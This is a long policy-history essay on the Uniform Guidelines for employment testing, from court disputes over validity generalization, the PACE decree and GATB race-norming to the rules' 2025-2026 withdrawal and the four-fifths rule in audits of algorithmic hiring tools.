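The critics of 2011 complained mostly about the text of the rules, but employers also had to deal with the agencies that enforced them and the judges who applied them. The rules as written, as enforced and as applied in court often differed.

| Issue | Uniform Guidelines | Agencies | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
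| Evidence from other workplaces | Allowed if job analyses show the same major work behaviors | The Labor Department relied on it; the EEOC opposed it in Atlas | Accepted in Pegues; rejected in Atlas because nobody had studied the jobs on site |
| Smallest acceptable correlation | None | Promised a closer look at low correlations with large adverse impact | Often looked for about .30 |
| New methods | To be evaluated once the profession accepts them | Published no evaluation of validity generalization | Decided case by case, with help from opposing experts |
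| Formal validation study | The normal answer to adverse impact | "Not necessarily required", according to the EEOC's memorandum | Not required, according to four justices in Watson |

The agencies disagreed about the new method. In 1978 they had wanted the government to take a single position, but within two years the Labor Department was defending its own tests with Hunter's testimony. By the mid-1980s its Employment Service was promoting a referral system built on validity generalization. According to the National Academies, its staff wrote a model plan for local offices in 1986 that was not official policy but was widely used in training workshops. Meanwhile the EEOC was arguing in court that Atlas could not use validity generalization. Both agencies had adopted the same rules, and neither position required a change to the text, which is good evidence that the wording did not settle whether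 they allowed the method.

The agencies could have settled the question without reopening the rules. They had already published 93 questions and answers explaining the text, and could have added another on what an employer had to show before relying on a meta-analysis. They might have explained there how broad a family of jobs could be, or which corrections they would accept. Instead, they left each employer to find out in litigation.

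An employer could not rely on the agencies' "bottom line" policy either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed workers who had failed a state promotion exam to sue even though Black candidates had done better than white ones in the final promotions.

Judges added at least one hurdle that was not in the text of the rules. Judge Cook quoted an appeals court in California that observed in 1985 that courts "generally accept correlation coefficients above +.30 as reliable". He counted the averages of .25 and .15 against Atlas, though he did not adopt a minimum. A firm threshold of .30 would exclude most employment tests, since their typical correlation is about .20.

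Such a threshold also depends on statistical choices that judges were poorly placed to make. Correcting the concurrent average of .25 for unreliable ratings gives .32 with Hunter's reliability figure of .60, but only .28 with the .80 that the National Research Council's committee chose later in 1989. The same evidence would therefore meet a .30 minimum under Hunter's assumption but not under the committee's. The agencies had avoided this problem by setting no minimum. But judges had to decide whether a correlation was large enough, and once a few of them had mentioned .30, lawyers on both sides had a number to argue about.

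## What the rules did to testing practice

Judges disagreed about what the Uniform Guidelines required, and employers had to keep hiring in the meantime. Some kept their tests but changed how they described, validated or scored them, while others stopped using them. Court and government records show in detail what happened to two large federal testing programs, but there is much less evidence about private employers.

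### Renaming the test

Section 14C let an employer defend a typing test as a sample of the work, without statistics on job performance, but barred that defense for tests of intelligence or judgment. Some employers therefore presented intelligence tests as measures of "ability to read" and "ability to solve problems". Almost every job involves some reading and problem solving, so an employer could nearly always find matching tasks in a job analysis.

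Renaming the test did not change who passed and failed, so the adverse impact was the same, and the scores predicted performance no better than before. On a strict reading the tactic should have failed, because the agencies had said that a test's content matters more than its label. But it is hard to separate a sample of the work from an intelligence test. A test on a page of the plant's safety manual is a fair sample of the work, while a test on drawing inferences from an unfamiliar essay is close to an intelligence test, and both measure "ability to read". The 1980 Guardians decision gave employers some reason to try the tactic, because it let New York City defend questions about fairly abstract abilities as samples of police work.

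It is hard to know how common renaming was, because a renamed test looks on paper like any other test defended by its content. Renaming also hurt research on testing. An employer that renamed a test did not need to compare scores with performance, so it had no reason to collect the data that would have shown whether the test worked.

### Pooling the studies

An employer that wanted statistical evidence but had too few workers could share a study with other employers, as section 8 encourages. Electric utilities did this through their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute. Sharing suited them well because power companies run similar plants and hire for similar jobs.

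Suppose ten companies each have 30 plant operators, and a test has a true validity of .20. A company that ran its own study would have a 19% chance of finding a significant correlation, so about two of the ten could expect to have evidence for the test. If the companies ran one study of all 300 operators, the chance would rise to 94%, and all ten could generally rely on the result.

Pooling came closer than any other employer response to what the agencies had asked for. It also helped research, because projects that used the same tests and performance measures in several organizations supplied some of the best evidence against situational specificity. But pooling was only useful to employers that could find others with the same jobs. The rules gave companies a legal reason to cooperate, though pooling would have had a statistical advantage without them.

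### Whether employers tested less

Many specialists believed that the law had driven employers away from testing. Madigan and colleagues wrote in 1986 that the use of psychological tests in hiring and promotion had fallen steadily for most of the previous 20 years, because employers would often rather drop a test than prove it valid. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in September 1975 that companies were dropping tests. Gottfredson wrote in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994) that Griggs "virtually paralyzed" employment testing in the short term.

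If Madigan and colleagues were right about the dates, the decline in employment testing began around 1966, when the EEOC published its first pamphlet on testing. That was 12 years before the Uniform Guidelines, which may have prolonged the decline but couldn't have started it. Employers had reason to worry about using tests by 1969, when 15% to 20% of all Title VII charges involved them.

Testing also remained common. *Employment Testing and the Federal Executive Agency Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, a law review article about one of the two rival sets of rules that preceded the Uniform Guidelines, called tests "pervasive" in public and private employment. It added that even an approximate count would be difficult. The article did not measure how much testing there was, and testing could have fallen a long way and still been widespread.

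Even a good count of test use would not show how much of the change the 1978 rules caused. The Uniform Guidelines covered most employers with at least 15 workers from the same date, so there was no similar group of exempt employers to compare with covered ones. Griggs, Albemarle and the EEOC's new enforcement powers had already given employers other reasons to avoid tests.

### The federal government gives up its own exam

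The federal government is the best-documented example of an employer dropping a test. In 1974 the Civil Service Commission introduced the Professional and Administrative Career Examination (PACE), a written test of cognitive and other skills for applicants to entry-level professional jobs in 118 categories. In 1979 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the commission's successor, called it the most thoroughly researched test in the history of federal hiring, according to the Justice Department's *Motion to Terminate the Consent Decree* (2025).

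OPM had done far more research than most employers could afford. It had a construct study of the written test, and it had criterion-related studies showing how scores related to performance, but these covered only four of the 118 job categories. For the rest, OPM would have had to argue that results from a few jobs applied to many. Schmidt and Hunter were making that argument, but no agency had formally endorsed it.

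Angel Luevano and other Black and Hispanic applicants sued in January 1979, claiming that PACE violated Title VII. OPM defended the test for two years. On 9 January 1981, eleven days before President Carter left office, the two sides asked the court to approve a settlement. The resulting Luevano consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order, gave OPM three years to phase out PACE, but OPM abolished the test at once.

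The decree set a harder standard than the Uniform Guidelines did:

- OPM had to develop a replacement that eliminated adverse impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer can keep a test with adverse impact if the test is valid and no equally valid alternative has less.
- Adverse impact existed if the difference in hiring rates was statistically significant or if the ratio was below 80%. Large agencies could therefore fail because of small differences, and small ones because of chance.
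- An agency that wanted its own exam had to show that it met all the applicable standards of the Uniform Guidelines. It then had to send the plaintiffs the full validity study 60 days before using the exam.

The last of these terms made the 1978 rules part of a court order, so federal personnel specialists would still have had to follow the old validation methods even if they had come to prefer newer ones.

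In the meantime, agencies could hire applicants without an exam if they had a college grade average of at least 3.5 or had graduated in the top tenth of their class. Another program gave preference to applicants who spoke Spanish or knew Hispanic culture.

OPM developed six replacement exams in the decade after the decree. Its studies found that all six had good validity and no overall unfairness to minorities, but the most valid also had the greatest adverse impact. In May 1990 it introduced another, Administrative Careers With America, which combined a cognitive test with questions about applicants' backgrounds to reduce the racial gap. The Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that studies the civil service, found that the exam predicted performance better than the temporary hiring programs. But it too had adverse impact, and agencies rarely used it after the mid-1990s.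 Some kept only a form of 156 self-rating questions, which the board found predicted performance far less well. By 2018 the résumé was the most common assessment in federal hiring, and very few agencies used cognitive or job-knowledge tests.

Most of this account comes from the Justice Department's request to end the decree, which the department wanted to show was unworkable. But the department relied on OPM's studies, published research and the board's reports for the history of the exams, so the order of events is fairly certain, though the explanation is less so. OPM stopped using PACE because of a settlement with stricter terms than the Uniform Guidelines, and neither the rules nor a judge had required it to stop. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Validity of Testing in Education and Employment* (1993) describes PACE as having been "judged to be racially discriminatory", but OPM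 denied liability throughout and the case never reached a verdict, so PACE might have survived a trial.

The decree lasted 44 years. The government moved to end it in March 2025. That July the two sides agreed that it had expired by its own terms, and a judge dismissed the case on 1 August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Luevano v. Ezell*. The title of Bloomberg Law's *Civil Service Test May Return as Trump Allies Eye Bias Standard* suggests that a general civil service test may now return.

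The State Department used a more selective exam as its main way to choose about 220 new foreign service officers a year from 18,000 to 22,000 candidates. In December 1988, facing a long-running lawsuit over discrimination against women, it suspended that exam too and began analyzing what skills the jobs required so that it could redesign the written part.

### The General Aptitude Test Battery

The U.S. Employment Service had the same problem as OPM, but it kept its test and changed the scores. Before 1980, state job offices made little use of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) to choose which applicants to send to employers. The service had validated the test for only a few hundred jobs, and it used low minimum marks on separate aptitudes, which wasted much of the information in the scores.

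Validity generalization seemed to solve both problems, because it let the service use the battery for every job in the government's occupational dictionary and rank applicants by one score per job family. But the test still had an adverse impact, since Black applicants averaged about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. Employers that hired in order of these scores would have to defend the test, and the service feared that most would refuse to use it.

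In 1980 the service decided to report scores in a way that removed the gap. According to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, the system worked as follows:

1. The job office combined an applicant's cognitive, perceptual and psychomotor results into a raw score for each job family.
2. It converted each raw score into a percentile among people of the applicant's own group, which was Black, Hispanic or "other". The comparison groups were workers who had taken the GATB in earlier validity studies.
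3. When an employer had a vacancy, the office referred applicants in order of their percentiles. It gave the employer the percentiles but not the applicants' groups.

In Gottfredson's example from a family of skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else. In another family, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 would both receive a 70. An employer that saw two scores of 70 could easily assume the applicants had done equally well on the test. Personnel specialists called the practice within-group scoring, and critics called it race-norming.

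Because the offices referred about the same proportion of each group, an employer that followed their rankings had little adverse impact to explain. The system spread quickly, and by 1986 at least 25 states used it in some offices. Michigan tested 73,600 applicants in 1985 and referred more than 26,000 people based on their scores. In Roanoke, Virginia, the model office, testing replaced the initial interview, and 80% of applicants took the battery.

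The program was hard to reconcile with the Uniform Guidelines, which the Labor Department had helped to write. Madigan and colleagues noted that it freed employers from running their own studies, replaced the detailed job analysis with a lookup in the occupational dictionary, and ranked applicants although the agencies had encouraged pass marks. It also held racial groups to different standards, which the rules appeared to forbid unless a test was unfair. The EEOC had taken no public position on the program by 1986.

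William Bradford Reynolds, who ran the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, considered within-group scoring to be intentional racial discrimination, and the department threatened to sue the Employment Service. In 1986 the two agencies agreed that the service would not expand the system until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed it.

This committee's 1989 report estimated the GATB's validity to be much lower than Hunter had. This mattered because the committee's case for adjusting scores depended on how often the test was wrong. The committee illustrated its argument with a study of 136 carpenters, grouped by whether they passed the test and whether their supervisors rated them as good workers. Gottfredson later used the same data to show what an adjustment would do. The last row of the table gives her results after raising every Black carpenter's score by about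 one standard deviation.

| Carpenters | Good workers who failed | Good workers who passed | Poor workers who failed | Poor workers who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 white | 11 | 60 | 11 | 9 |
| 45 Black | 8 | 8 | 24 | 5 |
| 45 Black, scores raised | 2 | 14 | 12 | 17 |

Without an adjustment, the test would have rejected half of the good Black carpenters but only 15% of the good white ones. It would have accepted 45% of the poor white carpenters and 17% of the poor Black ones. This can happen even when a test predicts performance equally well for everyone. A test with modest validity rejects many low scorers who could do the job, and if one group has lower scores on average, a larger share of its able members will be rejected. The National Academies committee thought it unfair for the test's errors to fall most heavily on people already at a disadvantage.

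An employer who has only the test results needs to know how many of the carpenters who passed are poor workers. The share was 13% for white carpenters and 38% for Black carpenters. The adjustment would let good Black carpenters pass about as often as good white ones, but it would raise the share of poor workers among the Black carpenters who passed to 55%. The comparison assumes that the supervisors rated both groups fairly.

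The committee considered an adjustment that would give equally able workers in each group about the same chance of referral. It would shrink the gap between the groups' average scores according to the test's validity:

remaining gap = original gap × validity²

A gap of one standard deviation would shrink to .09 at the committee's estimate of .30 and to .20 at Hunter's .45, so a weaker test would get a larger adjustment. Because the result was so close to within-group scoring, the committee slightly preferred the simpler system that the Employment Service already used. It also wanted employers to get a clearer account of what the scores meant.

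Most personnel researchers who responded were hostile. Gottfredson argued that low scorers of every race suffered from the test's errors, but only Black and Hispanic applicants would get an adjustment. The benefit would also go mainly to the highest-scoring Black and Hispanic applicants, since employers hire from the top of the list, rather than to the able people whom the test had wrongly rejected. Other critics said the committee had revived a definition of fairness that specialists had discredited years earlier.

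The committee was right that the errors fell unequally, and the carpenter example shows how large the difference could be. Its case for calling this a scientific reason to adjust scores was weaker. The data show how many more good workers and how many more poor ones would pass if scores were adjusted, but not how to weigh one against the other.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it illegal to adjust scores, use different pass marks or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. According to Gottfredson, EEOC staff had begun pressing several large companies to adjust their scores, and the committee's idea of fairness had appeared in the legislative history of a 1990 civil rights bill that the president vetoed. When this became public, the sponsors of the 1991 bill, who were already denying that it would lead to hiring quotas,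 agreed to the ban.

The Labor Department had proposed suspending the GATB for two years while it worked to improve the test's validity, but Congress acted before the department made a final decision. In December 1991 the department announced that it would continue to use the battery without the adjustments. Most state offices then stopped using it to refer applicants, because unadjusted scores could expose employers to lawsuits. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reported in 1993 that the offices that kept it had no clear guidance on whether the government would accept it as valid for a broad range of jobs.

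The GATB episode is good evidence of what adverse impact rules can do to a testing program, because the Employment Service chose its scoring system specifically to avoid adverse impact. After the 1991 Act banned that system, a state office that wanted to use the raw scores needed settled guidance on validity, which the agencies had never given.

### What improved

The law also made employers more careful. Before Griggs, a company could buy a test, set a pass mark and never check whether the scores were related to the work. The Uniform Guidelines gave employers whose tests had adverse impact a reason to analyze the job, compare the test with the job, and keep a record that an outsider could check. For example, Gulf Oil analyzed its jobs and the State Department reviewed foreign service jobs because someone had challenged their tests.

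The rules created work for specialists in validation, who had been scarce in the mid-1970s. Fischer, the first testing expert at the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors, writes that employers now routinely hire such experts when someone challenges a test. He describes careful test development as normal practice, with several rounds of trials to remove questions that are badly written or work differently for different groups. Even Gottfredson, a critic of how the law developed, says Griggs led psychologists to study bias and validity more seriously.

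Some of this expertise went into avoiding validation. Fischer says that an employer facing a claim usually begins by attacking the other side's statistics, because if there is no adverse impact, it does not have to defend the test.

Some broader evidence suggests that civil rights law made personnel management more formal. In *Equal opportunity law and the construction of internal labor markets*, Dobbin, Sutton and colleagues (1993) used the histories of 279 organizations to study when formal promotion systems spread. They concluded that equal employment law, rather than employers' wish for efficiency or control, was the main force behind the spread after 1964. The study concerns promotion systems and the law as a whole, so it supports the idea that employers responded to legal pressure with formal procedures but can't isolate the effect of the Uniform Guidelines.

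The strongest comparison comes from a related set of rules, the affirmative action requirements for federal contractors. Workplaces came under these requirements at different times, and some later left them, which let Miller (2017) estimate the rules' effect in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*. Five years after a workplace first came under the rules, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept rising at a similar pace after the rules no longer applied. Miller argues that this is partly because regulation led employers to invest in better ways of screening applicants, which they kept. Larger employers, which tend to spend more time on screening and use more methods, also have a higher Black share of workers. But Carmody, in a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, notes that Miller could not rule out other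 explanations with the data.

Contractors and most other employers had to follow the Uniform Guidelines, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the testing rules themselves. It does suggest that employers can keep better hiring methods after the pressure to adopt them has gone.

The other fear about the law was that employers would stop validating tests and hire by quota instead. Researchers writing in Regulation (2003), a Cato Institute magazine, found that fears of quota hiring after the 1991 Act were largely unfounded. Their finding covers the Act, not the 1978 rules, and quota hiring is hard to observe because no employer would admit to it. The Employment Service's percentiles came closest to open quota hiring, and few employers understood what they were.

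## Why the rules went unrevised and are now being withdrawn

In 1979 the agencies promised to change the Uniform Guidelines "if necessary" as psychology developed. Attempts to revise them in 1982, 1985 and 1998 failed. In 2026 the government began to withdraw the rules instead of updating them, for reasons that had little to do with psychology.

### Three attempts at revision

In July 1982 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, urged the four agencies to review and revise the rules, but they issued no new text. By 1985 Clarence Thomas, then chairman of the EEOC, wanted to change the rules for a different reason. He thought they relied too heavily on statistical gaps as evidence of discrimination. Civil rights groups objected, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the plan that October, and the EEOC never published a revision. The 1998 attempt also failed.

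The first two attempts had different aims. The agencies could have updated the technical standards without changing the employer's duty to justify a test with adverse impact, but Thomas criticized that duty. People who only wanted better science in the rules therefore had reason to fear that reopening them would also weaken the law.

### Why the text stayed the same

Four agencies shared the rules, and they had needed six years to agree on a common text. By the mid-1980s they openly disagreed about validity generalization and the Employment Service's scoring. In 2004 they proposed a small update, five more questions and answers about people who apply for jobs online, but never adopted it. The following year the Labor Department wrote its own definition of an internet applicant for federal contractors.

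Nobody was responsible for updating the rules, either. In section 5A, the agencies promised to evaluate new validation strategies once psychologists accepted them, but they set up no scientific committee and set no date for a review. The profession revised its *Standards* in 1985, 1999 and 2014, and industrial psychologists revised their own validation principles in 1980, 1987, 2003 and 2018, but the Uniform Guidelines went on citing the 1974 *Standards*. The recordkeeping requirements did get regular review, because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires the EEOC to ask the White House budget office to renew its approval of them every few years. That review covers the burden on employers, not whether the validation methods are still sound.

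Many employers disliked the rules but had reason to prefer them to an unknown successor. A company that had paid for a validity study had organized its report around the list in section 15, and a new list could have made that report incomplete. The agencies could have accepted old reports, as they did in 1978, but employers had no guarantee of that. In 1985 the National Association of Manufacturers defended the affirmative action rules for federal contractors when Reagan administration officials wanted to weaken them. Those were different rules, but large companies had built personnel systems around both. *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) gives employers similar advice about the current changes, warning that a company that dismantles its compliance systems now may have to rebuild them under a later administration.

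Court decisions limited what a revision could achieve. The majority in Atlas had still applied the 1970 wording, so a new text might not have changed what judges required. Courts might also have given a revision less weight than the text it replaced. In *General Electric v. Gilbert*, the Supreme Court had discounted an EEOC guideline partly because it contradicted the agency's earlier position.

A technical change to the rules would have changed who got hired, because cognitive tests have a large adverse impact on Black applicants. To defend such a test, an employer normally needed its own study or a closely matched one from elsewhere. If the agencies had accepted validity generalization, published research on a broad family of jobs might have been enough. Many psychologists saw this as a question about how to combine small studies, but civil rights groups saw that it could bring back a barrier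 Griggs had removed. Both were right about the effect of the change, so officials could not present it as a technical update. Leaving the text alone was easier for the agencies, because it was employers and judges who had to work with outdated rules.

### Whether lawyers and consultants caused the delay

Critics also suspected that lawyers and consultants had an interest in keeping the rules as they were. Consultants did earn money from validation studies, and they would have lost some of that work if published research had been enough to satisfy the rules.

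But some people in the industry stood to gain from a change. A test publisher could sell more tests if its customers did not have to pay for their own studies. Lawyers do not depend on the Uniform Guidelines for work, since employers need advice whenever the law is unclear. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect confidential analysis done through an employer's attorneys to become more valuable as the government provides less guidance.

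Self-interest may have made psychologists less eager to campaign for a revision, but it is a weak explanation for the government's failure to produce one. An interest in delay is not evidence of causing it, and the profession that earned the fees also produced the research that undermined the rules. Opposition in Congress and among civil rights groups helps to explain the failure in 1985, and the agencies' disagreements help to explain the rest of the decade.

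### The order against disparate impact

The withdrawal began with two executive orders. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246, the 1965 order under which the Labor Department regulated federal contractors' hiring. In April he issued Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allowed. The Justice Department later quoted the order's objection to a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups.

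On 2 February 2026 Andrea Lucas, the chair of the EEOC, asked the Justice Department whether the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII were constitutional as her agency interpreted them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel answered on 9 June that they were not. Its opinions generally bind the executive branch but not the courts.

The argument starts from the pressure that disparate-impact law puts on employers. The office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better on it, and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Court held that discarding the results was itself discrimination. The Constitution does not let the government push employers into decisions based on race, so the office concluded that Title VII must have a narrower meaning. On its reading,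 disparate impact is only a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, subject to three limits:

- The employer needs to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose.
- The worker must prove that the specific practice caused the gap.
- The worker must also identify an alternative that causes less of a gap and serves the employer equally well, including on cost.

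The Uniform Guidelines violate the first two limits. They treat validation as the main way to justify a test, which the office considers far more than the statute requires. They also make the employer responsible for finding which part of its hiring process caused the gap, although the worker should have to prove that. The office added that these requirements are costly and discourage new hiring practices.

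The Employment Service's within-group scoring gives some support to the concern about race-based decisions, although fears of widespread quota hiring after the Civil Rights Act of 1991 proved largely unfounded. The complaint about cost is also fair. The office cites a lawsuit over police promotion exams in Massachusetts, in which Boston successfully defended its exam, but only after a trial and an appeal.

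The legal reasoning is more open to challenge, because several key precedents concern other statutes. The idea that a practice need only be "reasonable" comes from a 2015 housing case. The idea that liability requires a strong inference of intent comes from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting rights case. In one passage the office quotes a Supreme Court order in another voting case and substitutes "Title VII" in brackets.

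The 1991 Act is another difficulty. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court had made disparate-impact cases easier for employers to win. The office reads the Act as reversing only the part of that decision about who carries the burden of proof. But Congress also stated that it meant to codify "business necessity" and "job related" as the Court had used them in Griggs and other decisions before Wards Cove. One of those decisions is Albemarle, which the office's discussion of validation does not mention. The office also presumes that high school graduation requirements are related to the job, although Duke Power lost Griggs partly because of such a requirement. The office explains that Griggs involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, but the Court ruled against the company while accepting that it had no such intent.

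### Why validity generalization played no part

The opinion presumes that aptitude tests are job-related. If that is correct, an employer needs no correlation between test scores and job performance, from its own workers or anyone else's. The opinion therefore does not rest on validity generalization, and the office did not argue that research had overturned situational specificity or that small local studies are unreliable. The table applies three standards to a company like Atlas, which had about 30 clerks and a cognitive test with adverse impact.

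| Standard | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines | A study of its own clerks, which it has too few people to run, or a suitable outside study and job analyses showing the same major work behaviors |
| Validity generalization, as the 1985 *Standards* allowed it | Pooled research on clerical jobs and evidence that its jobs resemble those in the research |
| Office of Legal Counsel | A plausible business reason for using the test |

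The third standard would protect weak methods as readily as strong ones. A company could probably defend an unscored interview by saying it wanted to meet the applicants, although research suggests some unstructured interviews predict nothing. Validity generalization would have counted against the interview.

The office's standard also changes who loses when the science is unsettled. The office held that a worker cannot win if an alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable". Suppose a rejected applicant argues that the company should have used structured interviews instead of a cognitive test. The 2022 estimates support the applicant, but the company could reply that other psychologists reject them, and that dispute might defeat the claim. Under the Uniform Guidelines, doubt usually counted against the employer, who had to prove the test was valid.

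### How each agency is withdrawing its copy

The four agencies adopted the same text in 1978, but each has its own regulations and is removing the rules by a separate route.

| Agency | Step | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management, successor to the Civil Service Commission | Removed references to the rules from federal hiring regulations | In effect since 31 July |
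| Labor Department | Repealed its copy for federal contractors | In effect since 26 October |
| EEOC | Plans to rescind the copy that covers most private employers | Sent to the White House for review in October |
| Justice Department | Its own copy was still in place in late July | No repeal reported |

The OPM rule follows the Justice Department's opinion directly. It took effect before the public could comment, and the comment period ran for 60 days afterwards. Federal agencies must still use hiring methods that are job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. The phrase "professionally developed" recalls the 1964 amendment on testing, whose vagueness led the EEOC to write its first guidelines. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* notes that the rule has little practical effect on private employers.

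The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) has a different basis. The department proposed in July 2025, nearly a year before the Justice Department's opinion, to remove its copy of the rules because the copy was part of its regulations under the 1965 order. The department stated that the repeal does not affect how other agencies apply the rules.

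The Justice Department had kept its copy as a statement of its own policy. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, still included that copy seven weeks after the department's lawyers declared the rules unconstitutional.

The EEOC has split its repeal into two parts. In its regulatory agenda, it scheduled a final rule for November 2026, effective January 2027, to repeal the interpretive parts, which include the validation standards. It planned a separate proposal to end the recordkeeping requirements, and that proposal must go through public comment. The EEOC gave no public comment period for the final rules on its agenda, although the agencies took comments on the Uniform Guidelines before adopting them.

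The EEOC has explained the plan only briefly. According to the law firm Seyfarth, in preliminary statements on its agenda it describes the affected rules in general terms as outdated, unnecessarily burdensome or inconsistent with later law. At a July meeting, Commissioner Kotagal defended the collection of workforce data partly because employers need it for validation studies. Lucas cited the Justice Department's opinion in reply and said a future proposal would deal with the issue. Law360 then reported that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House. The November target passed, and no outlet appears to have reported publication by early December.

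The speed of the withdrawal suggests that the agencies' disagreements had done much to prevent revision. In 2026 the court precedents and the employers' investments remained, and there was still no scientific committee, but a president had now given every agency the same instruction. Repeal was also easier than revision, because each agency could remove its own copy without agreeing on what should replace it.

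### What remains in force

Title VII still prohibits practices with an unjustified disparate impact, and workers can still sue their employers. They must first file a charge with the EEOC, but they do not need the agency's support. Judges can adopt or reject the Office of Legal Counsel's reading. They may also keep using the validation principles in the Uniform Guidelines, as the lawyers in the National Law Review point out. The office did not address age discrimination, which has its own statute and form of disparate-impact liability.

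The Uniform Guidelines protected employers less than the same lawyers suggest when they describe them as a "safe harbor" that employers are about to lose. An employer could never get a test approved in advance, and could follow the rules and still lose in court. But the rules told employers what evidence to collect. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's standard, an employer might need almost no evidence, while a judge who follows Albemarle could ask for a full study. A company that wants to be safe under either standard has to keep doing roughly what the 1978 rules required.

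State law makes this more likely. Some states and cities apply their own disparate-impact standards, and a growing number require pay data or audits of automated hiring tools. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, employers may still need to collect data on race and sex under some state laws.

### SIOP's change of position

In 2011 McDaniel and his coauthors called on SIOP to press for changes to the rules. In December 2025, after Executive Order 14281 but before the Justice Department's opinion, SIOP told the government that it "strongly opposes" rescinding them. If the agencies rescind them anyway, SIOP wants a modernized version based on advances in selection science.

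SIOP argued that without common guidance, employers would fall back on each manager's own idea of merit and face different standards in different courts and states. The four agencies had given much the same reason for uniform rules in 1978. SIOP added that the rules are now applied with five decades of accumulated knowledge. This can be true of practice even if McDaniel and his coauthors were right about the text. Specialists have learned to work around outdated provisions, but a judge or investigator may still apply them as written.

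At the time of the 2011 appeal, psychologists could compare the existing rules with a better version, but by the 2025 appeal the likely alternative was no federal rules at all, an outcome Outtz had warned the critics about. SIOP's preference for the old text is understandable, but its statement made modernization a fallback and did not identify the provisions SIOP would change. The statement does not mention validity generalization, the main scientific complaint for more than 30 years. It also does not propose a scientific committee or a review date, so a replacement could go out of date in the same way.

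## The four-fifths rule in audits of hiring algorithms

Federal agencies are removing the Uniform Guidelines, but the four-fifths rule they contain has spread to AI. Companies that sell software for screening job applicants design it to pass the rule, and since 2023 New York City has required employers to publish the ratio behind it. The vendors and the city copied the calculation that triggers the duty to validate a test, but not the duty itself.

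### How vendors met the rule

In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) looked at what these vendors disclosed. They started with 322 recruiting companies and kept the 18 that had English-language websites, sold predictive assessments for screening applicants, and described them in enough detail. In April 2019 they searched each company's whole website, including its reports and webinars. The assessments used questionnaires, recorded video interviews and computer games, and most vendors could adapt them to a client.

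Thirteen of the 18 websites gave no information about validation. Two vendors claimed to have validated their products, one gave some description of its process, and another, pymetrics, offered a small case study. Only Good&Co published several studies, which covered its measures of personality but not the algorithm that recommended candidates for "culture fit". The vendors may have had better evidence that they did not publish on their websites.

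They had more to say about bias. Fifteen mentioned it, seven discussed adverse impact or legal compliance, and three named the four-fifths rule. Every vendor that made a concrete claim about fairness meant similar selection rates. Several described much the same procedure:

1. Build a model that predicts the outcome the client cares about.
2. Run it on people whose race and sex are known, and compare the groups' selection rates.
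3. If one group's rate is too low, remove the inputs most closely correlated with race or sex, or give them less weight.
4. Test the new model, and repeat until the ratios are acceptable.

The finished model does not use an applicant's race, so the vendor avoids the race-norming that Congress banned in 1991. Removing inputs has a similar effect on selection rates but may reduce accuracy more, because it can discard information that helps to rank applicants. The Employment Service's percentiles kept applicants in the same order within each racial group. HireVue and pymetrics said the loss of accuracy was small. Raghavan and colleagues knew of no court challenge to removing inputs.

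The Uniform Guidelines normally require validation only where there is adverse impact, so a model adjusted to pass the four-fifths rule needs no validity study. Raghavan and colleagues concluded that validation then becomes a business decision instead of a legal requirement. Employers could already avoid validation by finding another test, but a vendor can easily try many versions of a model.

Later research has cast doubt on whether the adjusted models pass. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes pymetrics's records of about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of .90. The paper then tests each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below .80 and the gap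 was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 had adverse impact against them after a correction for testing many positions at once. Those positions drew about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

Pooling hid these results because a low ratio in one job can cancel out a high ratio in another. Raghavan and colleagues had also warned that a model's ratios depend on who applies, so a model that passes the vendor's tests can fail with an employer's applicants. The 2026 figures are also incomplete, since about 60% of applicants did not report their race.

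Bommasani and colleagues did not measure validity, but their description of pymetrics shows why it is uncertain. To build a model, the company recorded how at least 50 of a client's current employees played its games, and trained the model to distinguish them from random people in its database. The model therefore learned to recognize people who play like those employees. Finding out whether such people do the job better would take a study comparing scores with later job performance.

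Research on newer recruiting systems has the same weakness. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviewed 40 representative works and warned that better results on a company's past data do not prove better hiring or job performance. An AI agent's success at a recruiting task also does not make it a valid way to select people.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city that it uses the tool. The auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either.

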